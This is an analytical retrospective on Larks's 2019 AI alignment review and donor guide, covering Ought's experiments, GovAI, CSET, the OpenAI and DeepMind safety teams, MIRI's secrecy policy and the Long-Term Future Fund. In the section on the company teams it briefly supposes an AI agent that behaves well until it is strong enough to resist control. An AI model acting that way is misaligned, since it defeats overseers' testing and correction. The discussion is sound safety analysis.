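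AI Impacts had the same difficulty, since most of its work that year was still unpublished. Larks liked the small projects he could see, but wanted to see the large ones before judging further. In one of the small projects, AI Impacts argued that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had beaten professionals partly through unfair advantages such as very fast clicking.

FRI led no papers directly about alignment, down from four the year before. GPI published several philosophy papers that Larks considered relevant to alignment, including one on how an agent should act when unsure which decision theory is correct.

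### Ought's experiments

Ought was testing Paul Christiano's idea that a person who can't check an AI's answer to a hard question might be able to if the work were split into pieces that are each easy to judge. In its tests, people took the place of AI systems.

Ought first studied factored generation, in which a participant breaks a question into easier ones, passes these to other people and builds an answer from their replies. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants (Ought, 2018). In March 2019 it moved to factored evaluation, in which people split up the checking of an answer that somebody else has supplied. A participant who might have had to list all the nouns in a sentence under the old method would now only say which of two proposed answers was better.

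Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Interesting questions had needed enormous trees of sub-questions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding them piece by piece. Evaluation also suits machine learning because it yields a score for comparing behaviours, while generation only supplies examples to copy.

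In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, so never the whole thing. Two experts had read all of it. One was honest and the other tried to trick the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a smaller round of the same game, in which a new judge had to decide which expert's reply was honest.

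The method had not worked reliably by October 2019. Participants invented tactics that suited the rules of the game but were unlikely to work on other problems. The trees also grew too large again. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people working on 195 assignments, and did not reach an answer. Larks had described evaluation as significantly easier, which may be true of a single check, but the experiments still grew large.

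Larks refused to hold disappointing results against Ought. He argued that negative results are valuable, that perhaps all progress in such a difficult field comes from long shots, and that if Christiano was entirely wrong, it would be useful to find out early. The principle is good, because a donor who punishes failure will hear only about successes. But it applies to experiments that could show an idea to be wrong, and Ought itself had described its 2018 sessions as exploratory and not meant to provide substantial evidence either way. Ought had learned that its early methods were impractical, which is useful but much less informative about Christiano's idea.

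Ought (2020) published a better test a few weeks after the review. Experts made 49 claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, roughly half of them false, and supported each with sub-claims and quotations. Other experts added opposing quotations. Each judge saw one step of one argument, and a claim failed if the judges rejected any step. At the best settings, this procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and another reasonable choice lowered accuracy to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment shows that people who see only part of an argument can catch some bad arguments, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably.

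Ought then raised $3.8 million in donations, about a year and a half of its planned 2020 budget, which covered the funding shortage shown in Larks's table. It turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### GovAI, CSET and the new entries

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has no separate entry because it was still part of FHI in 2019. Larks listed two of its papers under FHI. Peter Cihon argued for putting safety requirements into international technical standards, but Larks doubted that this would help much before anyone knew which practices were safe. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. Larks noted that hacking, in their model, resembles invading a coast with too many beaches to defend.

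A third paper, by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, appears under "Other Research". It surveyed Americans' attitudes to AI, and Larks thought it showed that the public was very ignorant and easily swayed by the wording of questions. GovAI was hard for donors to notice because its papers were scattered across the review, which gave no budget or overall verdict for it.

GovAI, now led by Garfinkel, became an independent non-profit in 2021, so it did not close with FHI. In 2025 its research team grew from 11 to 17, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Larks's preference for technical papers gave donors little reason to look for a group like GovAI, which puts much of its effort into advising governments and training people to work in them.

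Four of the 18 entries were new: AI Safety Camp, the Leverhulme Centre, AI Pulse and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They replaced entries on the Australian National University, Google Brain, the Foresight Institute and Convergence Analysis. Larks thought the camp could be very valuable as a way into technical research, though he had never attended or spoken to anyone who had. AI Pulse, a group at UCLA's law school, had done fairly good work on near-term policy but seemed to have posted nothing since February.

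He was harder on a Leverhulme paper arguing that near-term and long-term worries about AI have a lot in common. He agreed with another reviewer that the paper reached this conclusion by counting unemployment and self-driving cars, which he considered near-term problems, as long-term ones.

Larks gave only a few lines to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that advises the US government on the security implications of new technology. He reviewed none of its papers because it had launched that year with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and he assumed it did not need more. That was a reasonable assumption about its funding, but it left readers without an assessment of its work. CSET is still active, and Helen Toner became its interim head in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Its website had a donation link in August 2026, so an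 assessment would now be of some use to small donors.

### The company teams

Larks rated the safety work at OpenAI and DeepMind as excellent. He called DeepMind arguably the most advanced AI research group in the world and its safety team "very sophisticated". Besides the work on reward tampering, he discussed a paper by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues on finding rare disasters before an agent goes into use. They looked for failures in earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which are easier to find and often carry over to the final version. Larks liked the idea but noted that it would work less well if greater ability brought new kinds of failure. For example, if an agent behaved well until it was strong enough to resist control, testing its earlier versions would not reveal the problem.

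OpenAI's entry covers more policy. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety targets and let private regulators compete to meet them. Larks could see why private regulators might be more nimble, but doubted that governments would give up the power, or that fixed targets would stay relevant once AI became very capable. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that alignment needs social scientists, because methods that learn from human judgment depend on how people actually make judgments. Larks agreed, but wished they had suggested more projects that a social scientist could start on.

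Larks gave most space to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write text that passed for human if the reader was not concentrating. OpenAI held back the full model because people might abuse it, and released larger versions in stages until November. Larks called this a noble effort to start a conversation about when researchers should release their work, although he doubted that the model was very dangerous and had the impression that many researchers thought OpenAI was showing off. Outsiders at least partly reproduced GPT-2, but researchers from OpenAI and MIRI persuaded them not to publish their version, which Larks found surprisingly heartening. The success was small because it depended on a few people being willing to listen, but it showed that a norm of restraint could spread beyond the company that proposed it.

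Even so, Larks advised readers not to donate to either company. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI, so a private donor could not noticeably increase what their safety teams did. A skilled employee could, and he recommended both as excellent places to apply. His advice about donations is hard to fault, but his career advice needed more argument, because companies have good reason to want the safety research that he discounted for making AI more capable. He did not say how an applicant should weigh this.

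OpenAI and DeepMind both still employ safety researchers in 2026, but OpenAI has had trouble keeping them. Clark, Askell and Christiano had left by the end of 2021. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a rival company, and Askell joined it. Christiano started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that small donors could support. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman AI, but dissolved the team less than a year later. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023 and kept a dedicated alignment group, which Rohin Shah went on to lead after leaving CHAI.

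## Which organisations it chose to fund, and how readers responded

Larks wrote his donation decisions in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. He wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before they saw his. Anyone could undo the cipher in seconds, and several of the entries on organisations already show in plain English which way he leaned. These are the decisions once decoded:

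| Organisation | Plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Donate | Impressive output, and few other chances to fund technical safety work |
| Ought | Donate | Very valuable project, and another of those few chances |
| GCRI | Donate | Strong record on a low budget; the fall in output might be bad timing |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donate | Reaches small projects that small donors cannot |
| AI Safety Camp | Perhaps | He knew too little about its finances |
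| AI Impacts | Not yet | He wanted to see its larger projects first |
| MIRI | No | Too little disclosure, and already a large budget |
| FHI | No | Some of the best research, but no clear need for money |
| CSER | No | Research not focused enough on AI risk |
| OpenAI and DeepMind | No | Excellent work that small donors cannot meaningfully support |

Larks did not state the amounts he donated, so readers cannot tell whether CHAI got most of the money or a quarter of it. He also gave no verdict on the other eight organisations.

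In 2018 Larks had chosen CHAI, GCRI and individual researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund pays individual researchers among others, so the 2018 and 2019 lists overlap more than they appear to, and Ought is the main addition. Larks also wanted to support PhD students but knew of few practical ways for a small donor to do so. A commenter, also writing in ROT13, thought a scholarship scheme would be good value, because picking a few people from about a hundred applicants is much like what CHAI and FHI already did when they chose interns.

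### How well the evidence supports the choices

CHAI has the best case on output, with two papers that Larks called excellent. It also had the longest reserves in his comparison, well above his 18-month guideline. Larks admitted that this made a donation less urgent, and that a considerable part of CHAI's work was on near-term issues. He gave anyway because there were so few places to fund technical safety research. That reason strongly influenced his decisions, but it is not in his rules for judging organisations. It is sensible, since the strongest technical teams were inside companies or already had enough money, but it leaves so few candidates that comparing output against budget hardly matters.

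Ought had no paper marked excellent, and its experiments had not yet worked reliably. Its reserves would run out soonest, so its need for money supports Larks' donation, though its output does not. Larks was betting on an idea, which is an odd choice for someone who said he put a lot more weight on historical results than other funders did.

The choice to fund GCRI is harder to defend. It had no paper marked excellent either, and Larks acknowledged that its output had fallen in a planned year of growth. AI Impacts had a similar excuse for its low output, and reserves that would run out sooner, but Larks gave GCRI the benefit of the doubt and asked AI Impacts to wait. He turned CSER down for lack of focus, yet GCRI's papers were hardly more focused on AI. Yearly spending per paper mainly about AI was about £267,000 at CSER and $250,000 at GCRI. GCRI's figure is lower, but not by enough to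 justify treating the two so differently. The better defence is that GCRI had impressed him for several years and one poor year should not cancel that. If so, he chose GCRI for its earlier record rather than for that year's papers.

The timing explanation was at least partly right. Larks listed four GCRI papers in the 2020 edition and at least eight works by its staff in 2021. Several of the later ones are about the environment or the moral standing of animals, so a donor who cared mainly about alignment got less than the count suggests.

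### MIRI and secret research

Larks had given to MIRI for many years because he thought its work was groundbreaking and that nobody else was likely to do it, but in 2019 he felt unable to donate "in good faith". In 2018 MIRI had adopted nondisclosure by default, keeping most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Larks took the case for secrecy seriously. A discovery about making AI safe might also help somebody build a dangerous system, which would make it an infohazard, the field's term for true information whose spread could cause harm. Researchers who know they will have to publish may avoid such topics altogether, much as people in business keep sensitive matters out of email. If saving the world requires secret research, somebody has to do it, and Larks was not sure that anyone was much better suited than MIRI. He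 also noted that donors who refuse to fund secret work give researchers a reason to reveal things they should keep secret.

Larks argued that a donor cannot pay people just because they say they are doing good things. An organisation that publishes little may have important secrets, but it may also have failed to produce anything, enjoy believing that its secrets are exciting, or be doing something bad. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested to Larks that they at least believed in their work. However, he pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless things. A donor could fund only people whose moral code they understand and trust completely, but Larks did not think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. He also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to possible recruits.

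This is a strong argument for a stranger and a weaker one for somebody who knows the researchers well.

The longest reply on LessWrong came from a reader who still endorsed donating to MIRI. The reader argued that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was open. Most of academia and industry took no interest, and the few people who engaged, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they didn't see why the approach would succeed. The reader had always relied on how clearly MIRI's leaders reasoned about the problem, and secrecy did not change that. The reader also doubted that the new secrecy policy was a cover for having no results, because MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release its earlier work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

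Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI and given it a substantial donation because it liked the logical induction paper. The first reader agreed, and recalled that Open Philanthropy had thought MIRI's earlier work "pretty terrible". The exchange supports Larks's position more than his critic's. Outside checks were rare, but one published result seems to have changed the mind of the largest funder in the field, which could not have happened if MIRI had kept the result private.

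A researcher funded by MIRI objected on different grounds, writing that donors may fairly judge an organisation only by its public output but should not rule it out for having a policy of secrecy. They suggested treating the unpublished work like administrative overhead, which is a cost but not a reason to refuse funding. The researcher had published most of their work, and another commenter said their own work at MIRI was also public.

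The objection is correct in principle. A donor can count MIRI's secret work as worth nothing and compare the resulting minimum value with other charities. However, the comparison has to use MIRI's whole budget, and its public output in 2019 was small for $6 million. Larks would probably have reached the same decision this way.

The reader who defended MIRI had one fear about the policy, which was learning years later that MIRI's researchers had gradually realised their work was doomed. Something close to this happened within about a year. Shortly after posting the 2020 edition, Larks added a note that MIRI was changing direction because its main line of research since 2017 was not making much progress, and that some staff would leave. Research often fails, and MIRI deserves credit for announcing it. Still, donors who had refused to give on trust had been right to be careful. Larks was less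 justified in dismissing MIRI's earlier statement that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, since it was one of the few public signs that the research was struggling.

Secrecy also causes problems after research has failed. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some areas, or the details of how it succeeded or failed. Other researchers may spend years repeating the same mistakes.

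### The change of mind on the Long-Term Future Fund

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, set up the fund in 2017 so that individual donors could let specialists choose the recipients. Larks joked that donors who find organisations too hard to evaluate now only have to evaluate the evaluators. He thought too many intermediaries would reduce donors' control, but considered this a weak argument against delegating.

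Larks had been sceptical of the Long-Term Future Fund in earlier years, because the person running it already had access to far more money through Open Philanthropy and made infrequent grants to large organisations that donors could easily assess for themselves. By 2019 Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Alex Zhu managed the fund. They supported a much wider range of work, and Larks admired Habryka's long public explanations of the grants. Larks liked the grants for individual research, events and online platforms best, and was less keen on paying people to improve their skills.

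His main complaint was that over a quarter of the money still went to major organisations. Donors chose the fund to reach small projects, so he thought they would have to regard the grants to large ones as a mild "tax". He repeated the point in the 2020 edition, where one reader accepted the tax as long as a meaningful share of the money reached projects the reader would never have heard of. That seems right, because if the managers think a large organisation is the best use of the money, a rule against funding it would make the fund worse.

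The largest recommendation was $300,000 for CFAR, just over 20% of the total. The fund paid only half, because a private donor covered the rest. Larks wrote that CEA, which had to approve every grant, had not approved the second half. Habryka replied that CEA had not rejected it and was still deciding when the donor covered it, and that he expected CEA would have approved it.

Larks also disliked that the managers resubmitted a grant that had drawn harsh criticism, which he considered accurate. He feared that some money might go to comfortable positions for members of the community. Habryka replied that the resubmission was not a second endorsement. Practical problems had delayed the grant, so CEA evaluated it properly only in the next round, and then turned it down. The managers had still recommended the grant originally, so the criticism of that judgement stands. The grant made up only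 1.3% of the year's total.

The managers had some protection against favouritism. Anyone with a possible conflict of interest noted it in a shared spreadsheet, the others decided whether that person should vote, and any manager could veto a grant, but they had not yet defined a conflict precisely. They also found some grantees through Zhu's personal networking, because few people who discussed alignment online had applied. This resembles the habit Larks distrusted among Bay Area funders. But he also believed that people with close knowledge should support new projects, and the fund let him rely on their knowledge when donating.

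### The funders he did not evaluate

Because of his conflicts of interest, Larks only described Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on giving away more than $15 billion. It listed four grants for AI risk in 2019, down from 11 in 2018, though their total value was larger. It also funded eight new PhD fellowships in AI, which were not restricted to safety research.

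Larks did not entirely avoid evaluation. Elsewhere in the post he criticised Open Philanthropy, fairly, for sometimes limiting itself to funding 50% or 60% of what a charity needed. He argued that this forces charities to spend money on marketing and donors to spend time on research, and at worst leaves good projects without funds.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund began with about $2 million, originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its first round gave $880,000 to six organisations, including $60,000 to GCRI, nearly a quarter of that institute's yearly budget. Since Larks offered no opinion, readers tried to judge the fund in the comments. One asked why it had supported OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness). Another answered that OAK teaches people who may influence AI to be kinder people. This commenter had found OAK's retreat professional but had decided against donating.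 One of the fund's recommenders said they had not backed the grant and could not speak for whoever had. Flint later wrote *Reflections on Larks 2020 AI alignment literature review* with OAK's support, so the grant may have helped produce at least one useful piece of criticism.

### Reception

Readers mostly welcomed the review. LessWrong's moderators curated it and called it one of the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research. Rohin Shah, then at CHAI, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he looked forward to the post every year and that anyone who wanted to donate in this area should read it. It had shown him how much work his newsletter left out. Shah was not a neutral judge, since CHAI was one of the organisations Larks chose to fund.

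Shah also thought that someone who wanted to understand the year's ideas needed a different kind of overview, which he said he might write himself. He did so in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, whose long version runs to about 8,300 words. In his next edition, Larks recommended it to readers who wanted to know what people had been working on and did not need to choose a charity.

It is harder to tell how much money readers gave because of the review. One reader said it would inform their donations, but that they had already been likely to give to some of the organisations Larks praised.

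### The later editions and what became of his choices

In 2020 Larks planned significant donations to CHAI and the Long-Term Future Fund, and probably one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which he liked for helping academic groups without distracting them from their mission. He again declined to fund MIRI because it had gone years without giving tangible evidence. He thought CSER had become more focused and productive. He did not mention Ought or GCRI in his decisions, although in 2019 he had said he would want to see more from GCRI.

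By 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was the only organisation Larks still chose. Many of the best researchers worked in companies or for charities that had enough money, and other groups disclosed too little for him to judge. He had asked organisations which group besides their own they would most like donors to support, and the fund was the clear favourite. Some of them might have hoped for its grants, but Larks thought this explained little of the result.

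Larks admitted that the fund's public disclosure had been weak that year, and accepted what its managers had told him privately. This is hard to reconcile with how he treated MIRI. Infohazards might explain why MIRI could not show him its work, but his readers could not check what the fund's managers had told him either. To his credit, he told readers not to treat his choice as a recommendation.

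Nuño Sempere reviewed the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants in 2021. By his count, roughly half had gone as well as expected or better, and he had too little information to judge about a quarter. That is a decent result for small, speculative projects, though it rests on one person's reading of limited evidence. Larks had hoped the fund would have enough money for skilled researchers to build careers on its grants, but it ran short of money in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a major donor from the field. CEA had let the fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, become independent, but the two announced a merger in 2025.

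Ought moved furthest from the work Larks had funded. It tested Christiano's idea for only a few more months before turning to Elicit, which became a separate company in 2023. CHAI changed much less and continued at Berkeley under its founder, Stuart Russell. It spent about 20% less than planned in 2020 because of the pandemic, which supports Larks's worry that it did not urgently need money. GCRI also continued as a small institute.

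Even without donors like Larks, MIRI increased its reserves from enough for 1.4 years to enough for 2.1 by the end of 2020. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. In 2025 its longtime leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book calling for a halt to developing superhuman AI. MIRI then held its first public fundraiser in six years. Donors can now see much more of what MIRI does, but most of it is the kind of outreach that Larks mostly left out of his comparisons and suspected was harmful.

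### Who does this work now

A commenter in 2019 suggested that if Larks ever stopped writing the reviews, he should ask the newsletter's writers whether they knew a successor. In 2021 Larks advertised for a research assistant, saying that he was spending more and more time collecting information and less analysing it, but no edition followed.

Different people have since taken on the surveying and the evaluating. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) sorts research by agenda and covers far more technical work than one person could read closely. It avoids commenting on quality, but links to one researcher's opinion of the year's best work. A reader can use it to find out who is working on a problem, but not whether those people deserve a donation.

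Zvi gives a full opinion of each organisation he lists. He promised to correct errors until the end of 2025, but said in most cases he had no time to debate his verdicts with the charities or to consider any he had left out. His guide is the closest current equivalent to Larks' review for a donor. It does not go through each group's papers for the year as Larks did, so anyone who wants to check a verdict against the research has to do most of the reading themselves.
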